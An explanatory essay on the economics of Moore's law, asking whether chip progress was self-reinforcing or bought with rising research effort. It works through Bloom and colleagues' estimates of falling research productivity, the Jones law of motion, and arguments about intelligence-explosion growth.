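# Whether Moore's law was self-reinforcing or bought with rising research investment

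## Moore's law and the industry that kept it going

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It held for roughly half a century, either because better chips helped engineers make still better ones, or because the industry spent more each year on improving them, or both.

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them, and more transistors let it store more data or do more arithmetic. Chipmakers use computers in their own work, so progress in chips could speed up further progress. The same could be true of any technology that helps with research into itself, including AI, and chips offer decades of data on the question.

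### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore was running the research laboratories at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, when he made his forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), an article for the trade magazine *Electronics*. He based it on the cost per component (a transistor, a resistor and so on). A small piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold five components or ten, so at first adding components lowers the cost of each. But every added component can also fail, so the yield, or share of chips that work, falls as circuits grow. Past a certain size, the losses outweigh the savings. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

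Many potential customers doubted that large circuits would work at all. Moore (2006) recalled their reasoning in *Moore's Law at 40*. Factories at the time made single transistors with yields of 10 to 20%, and if each transistor works one time in five, a circuit of eight works fewer than three times in a million. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, from a single transistor in 1959 to about sixty components in 1965, which is close to six doublings in six years. Ten more doublings give 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536 components.

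Two remarks in Moore's 1965 article bear on the cause of the trend. Moore wrote that raising yields required no fundamental research, that "only the engineering effort is needed", and that firms could raise yields as far as was economically justified. On this view, companies could buy progress by funding engineering. He also suggested that new "design automation procedures" might turn a logic diagram into a working circuit without any special engineering. If so, computers would help make their own successors.

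Ten years after Moore's prediction, the number of components per chip had grown as he expected, and he had co-founded Intel. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) divides the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into a given area. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly the removal of wasted space between components. This was the largest of the three factors, but it was running out. The newest memory design had almost no empty space left, and Moore thought further cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without that contribution, he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade.

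The slowdown to a two-year doubling came almost at once, sooner than Moore had predicted. He had counted on that memory design to keep the old pace going for a few years, but stray radiation from the packaging material erased its stored bits, and Intel dropped it after one product. Mollick (2006) finds the law's reputation as a "stable ruler" for companies hard to reconcile with this record, in which Moore himself changed the rule after ten years.

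### Three trends under one name

Moore forecast the number of components on a chip, and in its strict sense the law still refers to the number of transistors per chip. People also use the name for the fall in the cost per transistor and for the rise in computation per dollar. These are different quantities, although they moved together for a long time.

Intel's *Press Kit* includes cost in its definition, saying that the transistor count doubles "with minimal rise in cost". Chipmakers in effect sell silicon by area, and Moore said the price had been around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. If that price holds and twice as many transistors fit on an acre, each one costs half as much. By 2006 the average transistor sold for about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. A chip can also gain transistors by getting bigger, but that doesn't lower the price of each. Using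 *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues found that the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold in the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 processor, while the number per processor rose 16,000-fold, with larger chips and tighter layouts accounting for the difference.

Computation per dollar depends on much more than manufacturing. Doubling the transistors in a single processor raises its performance by only about 50%, which engineers at Intel called Pollack's rule. But processor architects found ways to get more work out of each transistor, and Danowitz and colleagues estimate that their contribution to performance since the 80386 nearly equals that of better manufacturing. The growth in computation per dollar also began decades before the transistor. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* describes the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil,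 who estimated calculations per second per $1,000 back to about 1900 and found exponential growth through mechanical calculators, relays and vacuum tubes.

Any estimate of what research achieved depends on which trend is used. Transistor counts leave out the gains made by chip architects, while computation per dollar includes them. An estimate based on computation per dollar therefore has to count the architects' salaries as research spending.

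### How a chip comes to exist

Designers decide what a chip must do, plan its architecture and test the plan before manufacturing begins. Because a modern chip has billions of transistors to place and connect, they rely on design automation software, which turns a description of a circuit into a checked layout. They also license ready-made blocks, such as a memory interface, from other firms.

The finished layout becomes a set of masks, which are plates that each hold the pattern for one layer of the chip. A mask works much like a slide in a projector. Light blurs and bends at this scale, so engineers distort the mask's pattern to compensate, and it often looks different from the pattern they want on the silicon. Working out the distortion takes heavy calculation, which the industry calls computational lithography.

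A fab is a factory that makes chips in rooms with almost no dust. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle. Machines lay a thin film of material on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon, and cover it with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through the mask, and its optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the coating. In the most common process, the light makes the exposed parts soluble, so a developer washes them away. Gases or chemical baths then etch the pattern into the material underneath. Where the chip needs transistors, another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The fab repeats this for each layer. There can be up to 100 layers, each lined up with the others to within nanometres (billionths of a metre), according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Finally, a diamond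 saw cuts the wafer into chips, which are packaged for protection and tested for defects and performance.

Few companies handle every stage of making a chip. Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD design chips and own no fabs. TSMC and UMC are foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs under contract, while Intel and Samsung do both. Specialist firms write the design software, and others handle packaging and testing. The fabs buy their machines from other companies, including ASML for lithography and Lam Research for etching. Design accounts for about half of the value added in the whole chain, according to the OECD's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Mexico*, but fabrication accounts for nearly two-thirds of the capital spending. A count of the research behind Moore's law therefore has to include all these suppliers as well as the companies whose names appear on the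 chips.

Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing technology a process node. Nodes are named after lengths in nanometres, such as 130, 90, 65, 45 and 32. Each number is about 0.7 times the one before, and since 0.7 squared is roughly a half, a transistor at each new node takes up about half the area. The numbers were once rough measurements. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, they have not matched any physical dimension on the chip since about the 22 or 28 nm generation.

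### Why smaller once meant faster

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). If engineers divide a transistor's voltage and every length in it by some factor κ, and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ, the electric fields inside keep the same strength and the transistor still works the same way. Each circuit switches κ times faster and uses 1/κ² as much power and area, so the heat from each square millimetre does not change. The team built transistors at two sizes, one five times smaller than the other (κ = 5), and their measurements largely agreed with the theory.

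A new node typically had a κ of about 1.4. The table shows the effect of one such step with and without a lower voltage. It follows the reasoning in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

| After one shrink by 1.4 | Voltage falls in step | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | 2 times | 2 times |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
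| Energy for each switch | 0.36 times | 0.71 times |
| Power of the whole chip at the higher speed | unchanged | 2 times |

Scaling depended on lowering the voltage, which could not continue forever because transistors leak a little current even when they are off. In their 1974 paper, Dennard and colleagues found that this leakage was the one property that did not scale. It grows about tenfold each time the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, drops by a tenth of a volt. Cutting the threshold once by a factor of 1.4 from the traditional 0.8 volts multiplies the leakage roughly 200 times. This hardly mattered while the leakage was minute, but by the 90 nm node, in the mid-2000s, it had become a significant part of the chip's power use, and chipmakers all but stopped lowering voltages.

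Chips had never followed the theory exactly. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts into the 1990s so that chips would work with existing equipment, and designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors alone would have allowed. Power per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold from the 80386 to the chips of 2005. By then chips used close to 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove, and clock speeds had already levelled off in the early 2000s. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors but used them to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which speeds up a program only if a programmer can split its work into parallel parts. This matters for self-reinforcement because faster design software helps engineers design the next chip. Each new node sped up that software almost automatically until the mid-2000s, after which any speedup depended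 much more on the software itself.

### The size of the rise, and what might explain it

Doubling every two years means growing by about 35% a year with continuous compounding, because the natural logarithm of 2, divided by two years, is 0.35. Over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, that rate gives growth by a factor of e<sup>0.35 × 43</sup>, or about 3.4 million. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so a chip in 2014 would have about 8 billion. Processors of the 2010s did have transistors in the billions.

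Moore thought the law was "really about economics". Carver Mead, the engineer who named it, attributed it to belief, since people who expect progress will work and pay to bring it about. The Technium's essay objects that expectation cannot fully explain the trend, because batteries also had eager buyers and investors but improved far more slowly, and some exponential trends ran for years before anyone noticed them. The objection is fair, but it shows only that money and will are not enough without a technology that responds to them. The same essay reports that IBM, which had improved the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year for decades, raised its target to 60% in 1990 to hold off competitors. Research spending rose across the disk industry, and by the end of the decade density was growing by more than 100% a year, so at least in this case extra effort seems to have sped up progress.

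Chips kept to a much straighter line, which is harder to interpret. It could have come from a fixed number of engineers, if better computers made them more productive just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work, or from an ever larger number of engineers whose tools never improved.

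## What it means for a technology to be self-reinforcing

Calling a technology self-reinforcing can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a feedback loop exists, so that better chips help engineers make the next ones. A stronger claim is that growth would slow without this loop, because the work gets harder and the same engineers with the same tools would make slower progress. The strongest claim is that the loop makes growth accelerate, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

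Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have feedback loops. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the much rarer case where growth speeds up even though outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed.

Progress in chips can lead to further progress in two ways. In the technological loop, better chips make chip research more productive. In the economic loop, better chips raise sales, which pay for more chip research; this can add engineers without making any of them more productive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both loops together and finds that growth becomes faster than exponential if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns. The two loops could therefore produce such growth together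 even if neither could alone.

### The law of motion

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is the research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent β measures diminishing returns, or how quickly proportional gains get harder as the technology improves. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.75, because some researchers duplicate each other's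 work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A<sup>−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>. When β is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the level of the technology, so a fixed team can produce the same percentage growth forever. Paul Romer's influential 1990 growth model has β = 0 and λ = 1. When β is 1, the same team's growth rate halves every time A doubles.

Economists disagree on λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues set it to 1 in their main estimates. They measure research by spending divided by wages, which already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid recruits. They also expect duplication to matter less when research expands over decades than when a laboratory doubles its staff in a year. But Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs.

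Now suppose that research input grows at a steady rate n. Then E<sup>λ</sup> grows at λn a year. If the technology grows at a rate g, A<sup>−β</sup> shrinks at βg a year. The growth rate stays constant only if the two cancel, so βg = λn, which gives

g = λn/β

The technology's growth tends towards this rate. If it grows faster, the work gets harder more quickly than research input rises, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, research input rises faster than the difficulty, and growth speeds up.

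The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so the steady growth rate is r times n. With r = 2, a 10% yearly rise in research input produces 20% yearly growth in the technology. r is also the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses cumulative input because a technology rests on all the work that has gone into it, so doubling the workforce overnight does not double the technology.

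This derivation contains no feedback loop. Research input can grow for reasons unrelated to the technology, so the straight line of Moore's law is not evidence of a loop.

### When research input grows with the technology

The model contains a feedback loop if E rises in proportion to A, as it would if the technology did all the research on itself. Replacing E with A in the law of motion gives dA/dt = A<sup>1−β+λ</sup>, so the growth rate is A<sup>λ−β</sup>. As the technology improves, growth slows if λ is smaller than β (r below 1), stays exponential if they are equal, and accelerates if λ is larger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains the same derivation and uses the term "hyperbolic growth" when r is above 1.

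The table follows three technologies that all start out growing at 35% a year, the pace of Moore's law, with λ = 1.

| Returns to research | Growth rate | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 (β = 2) | halves with each doubling | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| r = 1 (β = 1) | stays at 35% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| r = 2 (β = 0.5) | rises 1.4-fold with each doubling | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |

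With r = 0.5, the technology improves by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. With r = 2, doubling times shorten so quickly that the technology level in the equation reaches infinity after 5.7 years.

Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 as any system approaches its physical limits, so acceleration would be one part of an S-shaped curve. The acceleration can still last a long time. Their example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. More people meant more farmers and more people to think of better ways to farm.

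Acceleration can also stall when the loop improves only part of a process. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two necessary steps whose costs add up. The loop makes only one step cheaper, and once that step costs almost nothing, improving it further barely changes the total. They call acceleration that stalls this way a growth spurt.

The threshold at r = 1 applies only if research input keeps pace with the technology. With a fixed number of researchers whose tools never improve, the technology with r = 2 starts at the same 35% growth rate, but that rate halves after 5.7 years. A high r therefore does not by itself imply acceleration, which is why chips could improve at a steady pace with an r of about 5, the value that follows from Bloom and colleagues' estimates.

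Real technologies usually lie somewhere between these extremes, with people doing the research and the technology making them more productive. Suppose that r is still 2, that the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, and that each 1% improvement in the technology makes them 0.1% more productive. Effective research input then grows at 12.5% a year and the technology at 25%, compared with 10% and 20% without the productivity gains. The loop speeds up growth, but growth would be steady without it.

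If hiring then stops, growth fades because the loop is too weak to sustain it. With r = 2, research input has to rise by 0.5% for every 1% improvement in the technology to keep the growth rate constant, but the loop supplies only 0.1%. If it supplied exactly 0.5%, the loop could keep growth steady with a fixed staff. Anything above 0.5% would make growth accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues call the exact balance a "knife-edge". If the technological loop had been slightly too weak or too strong, the line would have curved over several decades, whereas research effort that grows at a steady rate gives a straight line for any positive β. This counts somewhat against the idea that the loop alone produced Moore's law.

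### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the view that faster tools help people build still faster ones. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that progress speeds up because each stage of a technology provides the tools for the next. In an essay for the website Edge, he pointed out that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, designers chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

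Kurzweil's 2001 essay also describes an economic loop in which people devote more resources to improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. The essay includes a small mathematical model in which better tools alone produce steady exponential growth, and only rising spending makes that growth accelerate. In the model, computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which is the r = 1 case and gives what Kurzweil calls a "regular Moore's Law". He then adds spending on computing that itself grows exponentially. This makes the percentage growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending, so it rises as spending does.

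Even the steady growth depends on Kurzweil's assumptions that computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge and that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. Together, these assumptions set β at exactly 1 in the law of motion with λ = 1. He calls the first conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. If knowledge raised computing power more than proportionally, the tools alone would make growth accelerate. But if each addition to knowledge took more computing than the last, which the second assumption rules out, growth could fade. He does not estimate either relationship in his model.

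Ray Kurzweil's "The Law of Accelerating Returns" presents evidence of acceleration from 49 computing machines. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. But spending was also rising, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the speedup came from better tools.

### Good's argument and Felten's reply

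The statistician I. J. Good made a more radical argument in 1965, the year of Moore's first forecast. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, later extended the argument and debated it with the economist Robin Hanson.

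Good's reasoning gives grounds to think that such machines could do their own research, which lets E grow along with A in the law of motion. It does not establish that r is above 1, and unless it is, the machines would keep improving but at a falling percentage rate. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that some scarce input could limit the loop even if machines did all the research.

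Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Good in a series of blog posts in January 2018. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he found it hard to see how the growth of machine intelligence could literally become infinite. The next day, he argued that exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially without causing an explosion in its owner's wealth.

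Felten then suggested that growth might be slower still, using computer chess as his example. Elo ratings measure players' skill, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. For more than 30 years the best programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line, while their computing power grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar pace. If designing machines works like this, the speed of a machine's self-improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, so each doubling of intelligence adds only a fixed amount to that speed. After a time T, intelligence has grown roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. This is close to the r = 0.5 row of the table, where a technology that does all its own research improves by a constant amount each year.

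The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Every extra 100 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds. Erdil and colleagues warn that it may not be clear whether to use a measure of progress, its logarithm or its exponential for A. Settling this for machine design would require measuring how much a better designer speeds up the next design. Felten also goes too far in treating the case against infinite growth as ruling out any growth faster than exponential. The human population grew faster than exponentially for centuries without becoming infinite.

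Felten finds it "very plausible" that machine design has steep diminishing returns, as chess does, though he does not claim to know this. That plausibility is enough to rebut Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine can improve itself indefinitely without setting off an explosion. Whether it sets one off depends on how β compares with λ.

### What it means to buy progress

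An industry has bought its progress if that progress slows when research effort stops growing. Research effort is the number of researchers that research spending could hire, calculated by dividing the spending by the wage of skilled workers. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In their version, research effort has to keep growing to hold the growth rate constant.

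Progress that depends on rising research investment would continue for a while after an industry stopped hiring. In the earlier example with fixed staff and unchanging tools, the technology improved fourfold before its growth rate halved. A few years of steady growth after a hiring freeze would therefore be weak evidence that an industry could sustain its progress without adding researchers.

An industry can depend on rising research investment for its progress even if its tools improve. Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by the research effort behind it, and better tools raise it by letting each researcher achieve more. Bloom and colleagues point out that discoveries outside the industry, such as one in materials science that improves chips, raise it too. If research productivity falls anyway, the work has become harder faster than better tools and outside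 discoveries could make up for.

Progress can be bought with research spending and also be part of the economic loop. If chipmakers could hire more researchers only because better chips had raised their sales, Moore's law helped fund its own continuation. It would still have slowed if they had spent the extra money on something else.

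## How many researchers Moore's law took

The standard estimate of the growth in chipmakers' research effort comes from Bloom and colleagues, who published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in April 2020. They found that research effort on chips rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, and by the end of the period a given amount of effort produced about an eighteenth as much growth as at the start.

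If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have raised the growth rate 18-fold, to about 630% a year. By 2014 the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every 40 days.

### Whose research they counted

Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a processor grew by a constant 35% a year from 1971 onwards, rather than measuring each year's growth, because the counts lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If Moore's law slowed towards the end of the period, research productivity fell by more than they report.

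Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment worldwide, using data mostly from Compustat, a database of company accounts. The list includes Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as companies that few people now remember, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving these out would make the industry of 1971 look smaller than it was and its later growth look larger. Intel, then three years old, accounted for only 0.4% of the 1971 total. The totals exclude the cost of building fabs.

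Many of these companies also made other things, such as televisions and calculators. To separate out the chip research, the team used American patents, which are coded by subject, with H01L covering semiconductors. If 30% of a company's patents over the previous few years had this code, the team counted 30% of its research spending.

A broad series applies this rule only to conglomerates such as IBM, RCA, Toshiba and Samsung, and counts all research spending by specialists such as Intel. A narrow series applies the rule to every company. The choice makes a big difference for Intel, because semiconductors accounted for 75% of its patents in 1970 but just 8% in 2010. The narrow series probably suits a count of transistors better, since work on processor architecture or software does not put more transistors on a chip. The headline figure of 18 comes from the broad series.

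### Why they divided by wages

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Correcting for inflation alone would have been misleading. Even if a fixed number of researchers could produce the same percentage growth forever, their wages would rise as technology improved. Spending adjusted only for inflation would then rise while growth stayed the same, so research productivity would seem to fall. Dividing by wages removes this effect.

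The result differs from a headcount because laboratories also spend money on equipment and materials. It also depends on the wage used. More Americans went to college over these decades, so the average graduate may have become less talented. In that case, pay for a given level of talent rose faster than the wage figures show, and research effort grew more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimate. They repeated all their calculations with GDP per person in place of the graduate wage and got similar results.

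### How far the figure could move

The table gives their alternative series for 1971 to 2014. Since they hold growth constant at 35%, research productivity falls by the same factor as effort rises. In the rows marked "half weight", they halve the spending of conglomerates and of newer companies, such as Micron and SK Hynix, that focus on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars.

| Spending counted | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity per year |
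|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Broad (headline figure) | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Broad, half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% |

Giving the conglomerates less weight raises the estimated growth in research effort because they did so much of the early research. Halving their spending cuts the 1971 total by a larger proportion than the 2014 total. The figures for Intel and AMD mainly reflect the growth of two young companies. Moore's law was the work of a whole industry, so the relevant figures are those in the first four rows, which range from 8-fold to 26-fold growth.

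In slides from March 2018, Bloom and colleagues also measured progress by total factor productivity, the amount of output an industry gets from given quantities of labour, capital and other inputs. By this measure, research productivity fell 5-fold with narrow spending and 11-fold with broad spending. These declines are smaller, but research productivity falls whichever series is used.

Discoveries made outside the industry could still bias the result. If chipmakers benefited from more of them in the 1970s than in the 2010s, that difference explains part of the decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that this happened. According to an essay published by the OECD, there is considerable consensus that steady proportional gains have tended to require ever more research effort, although economists still argue about how to interpret this measure of research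 productivity.

### Why the first draft had 75-fold

A much larger number also circulates. In a draft dated January 2017, Bloom and colleagues wrote that doubling chip density took more than 75 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The exact factor was 78, which implies that research productivity fell by 10.1% a year. By September 2017 they had revised the factor down to 18.

Both versions used the same period, 35% growth rate and wage measure, but their lists of companies differed. The January draft left out fifteen large firms, including AT&T, IBM, RCA, Toshiba, Philips and Samsung, because the team had not yet found a way to separate their chip research from everything else they did. It counted fixed shares of the research at two other diversified companies, 21% at Motorola and 50% at Texas Instruments. Unni Pillai, an economist who helped assemble the data, had warned that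 leaving out firms like AT&T and IBM might slightly overstate the growth of research. The team was already working on the patent method that later allowed it to include conglomerates such as IBM, RCA, Toshiba and Samsung.

Pillai's "slightly" was a large understatement. Intel made up 2.7% of the 1971 total in the January draft but only 0.4% in the September version. If both versions count Intel's own research in full, the revision made the 1971 total about seven times larger. Because the revision also cut the estimated rise from 1971 to 2014 from 78-fold to 18-fold, it would have increased the 2014 total by only about 60%. The draft would therefore have missed most of the chip research of 1971 but perhaps a third of that of 2014.

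Patents also explain why Intel's figure fell between the two versions. The January draft shows Intel's research effort rising 1,265-fold because it counts all of the company's research throughout. Counting only the share that matches Intel's semiconductor patents reduces the increase to 347-fold.

The revision is an improvement, since large electronics companies did much of the early work on chips. But it also shows how much the estimate depends on the amount of research counted for 1971. The industry was small then, and its spending is hardest to trace. A mistake of a few hundred researchers in that year would change the estimate far more than the same mistake in 2014.

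### From 18-fold to diminishing returns

With λ = 1, the formula for steady growth, g = λn/β, gives β = n/g. Research effort on chips (n) grew by about 7% a year and the number of transistors (g) by 35%, so

β = 7/35 = 0.2

and the returns to research, r, are 35/7 = 5. Each doubling of research effort went with five doublings of the number of transistors on a chip, a 32-fold increase. At the pace of Moore's law, five doublings take about ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort every decade.

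The value of λ barely affects r. Bloom and colleagues repeated their estimates with λ = 0.75, to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, and found that research productivity in chips fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. That lowers β to about 0.15, but r, which is λ divided by β, is still about 5. Anyone who knows the two growth rates can therefore calculate r without knowing λ. Cunningham and colleagues propose the same ratio for measuring the returns to AI research.

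Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and describe its results as rough estimates. It works only if technology and effort have both grown steadily for long enough to settle into balance. Any error in measuring effort also carries over into the estimate of r. The narrow series gives an r of about 7.3, and the broad series with half weight for conglomerates gives 4.6. The January 2017 draft would have given 3.5.

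A separate estimate falls in the same range. Davidson's 2023 study of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, used data from 2006 to 2022 and put r, the returns to hardware research, at about 5.2, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this estimate for chip research. Davidson's data start 35 years later than those of Bloom and colleagues and end well after theirs, so an r of about 5 does not seem to depend on the boom years of the 1970s and 1980s.

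### Chips compared with everything else

Bloom and colleagues applied the same method to farming, medicine, individual companies and the whole American economy. For farming, they compared growth in crop yields per acre with spending on breeding and genetic modification. For companies, they compared sales growth with research spending. For the economy, they used total factor productivity. The last column of the table, calculated from β, shows how much a technology could improve before research productivity fell by half.

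| Technology | Period | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Improvement that halves research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 32-fold |
| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 88% |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 32% |
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 25% |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7.3% | 6.3 | 12% |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6.1% | 6.8 | 11% |
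| Corn | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 10% |

The economy's β of 3.1 is the published value, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports; the September 2017 working paper had 3.4. Chips have by far the smallest β in the table. Across all the cases, the only series with a lower β is the one for cotton that includes research on herbicides and pesticides. Research productivity in that series rose slightly over the forty years, which gives a negative β. With the same research included, the other three crops have values between 3.7 and 4.5.

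Research on corn seed has had steeply diminishing returns. Research effort rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but the combined yields of corn and the three other crops grew by only about 1.5% a year, roughly doubling between 1960 and 2015. Chip research effort rose by a similar factor, but the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold.

Medicine has no β because its progress does not compound in the same way. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by a fairly constant 1.8 years each decade, not by a constant percentage, so Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved. Research productivity against cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell, so a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over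 one in 2006. The number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend, while spending on drug research rose steeply. Research productivity in drug development had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but it partly recovered, and by 2014 the overall fall was 5-fold.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have much milder diminishing returns. This is because the yearly fall depends on how fast a technology improves as well as on how quickly it gets harder to improve. When growth is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, so an industry that expands its research quickly will see a fast decline even if its problems are getting harder only slowly. β corrects for this by dividing the decline by the progress made. The 6.8% figure mostly reflects how fast the industry was hiring, whereas AEA's *A dearth of ideas*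 (2020), a summary from the association that published the article, suggests that creativity in the semiconductor industry is slowing down.

Bloom and colleagues think the chip industry hired researchers so fast because chips are useful almost everywhere, which made better ones worth the rising cost. They go too far in saying that research on chips grew faster than research in any other part of the economy, since their own figures show that research on corn and soybean seeds grew faster, at nearly 8% a year.

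A common doubt about the study is whether chips are typical. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) mentions the possibility that Moore's law is a bad example because chips are running into physical limits. But until at least 2014, research productivity in chips fell far less with each doubling than it did elsewhere.

The team also looked at solar panels, the price of light, the speed of aircraft and the cost of reading a human genome, but dropped them because it could not work out how much research had gone into each. Some of these might have a β as low as that of chips, so chips may not be the most favourable technology of all. The comparison also depends on the units, since doubling the transistors on a chip is not obviously as large an achievement as doubling the yield of a cornfield.

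### If the industry had stopped adding researchers

These figures make it possible to estimate what would have happened if chipmakers had kept their research effort constant from some year onwards. Set the technology level A to 1 in that year. With λ = 1, the growth rate starts at 35% and then falls as A<sup>−0.2</sup>. This means that A<sup>0.2</sup> rises by a constant 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 each year, so after t years

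A = (1 + 0.07t)<sup>5</sup>

After ten years the expression in brackets is 1.7. The number of transistors on a chip has risen by a factor of 1.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 14. Its growth rate has fallen to 35% divided by 1.7, or about 21%. If research effort had kept growing at 7% a year, the number of transistors would have risen 33-fold and would still be growing by 35% a year.

| Years after the freeze | Transistors per chip, effort growing 7% a year | Transistors per chip, effort frozen | Growth rate, effort frozen |
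|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8-fold | 4.5-fold | 26% |
| 10 | 33-fold | 14-fold | 21% |
| 20 | 1,100-fold | 80-fold | 15% |
| 43 | 3.4 million-fold | 1,000-fold | 9% |

The gap is modest after five years but enormous by 2014. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen from the 2,300 of Intel's 4004 to about 2.4 million by 2014, the level that Moore's law implies for about 1991. In 2014, they would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two.

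Different assumptions change these numbers, but the rise by 2014 remains a tiny fraction of 3.4 million-fold. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.15, the number of transistors rises about 17-fold in the first ten years, a little more than before. If effort really grew at 4.8% a year, as in the narrow series, freezing it in 1971 would have limited the rise to about 3,500-fold by 2014. With the 10.1% in the January 2017 draft, the rise would have been about 330-fold.

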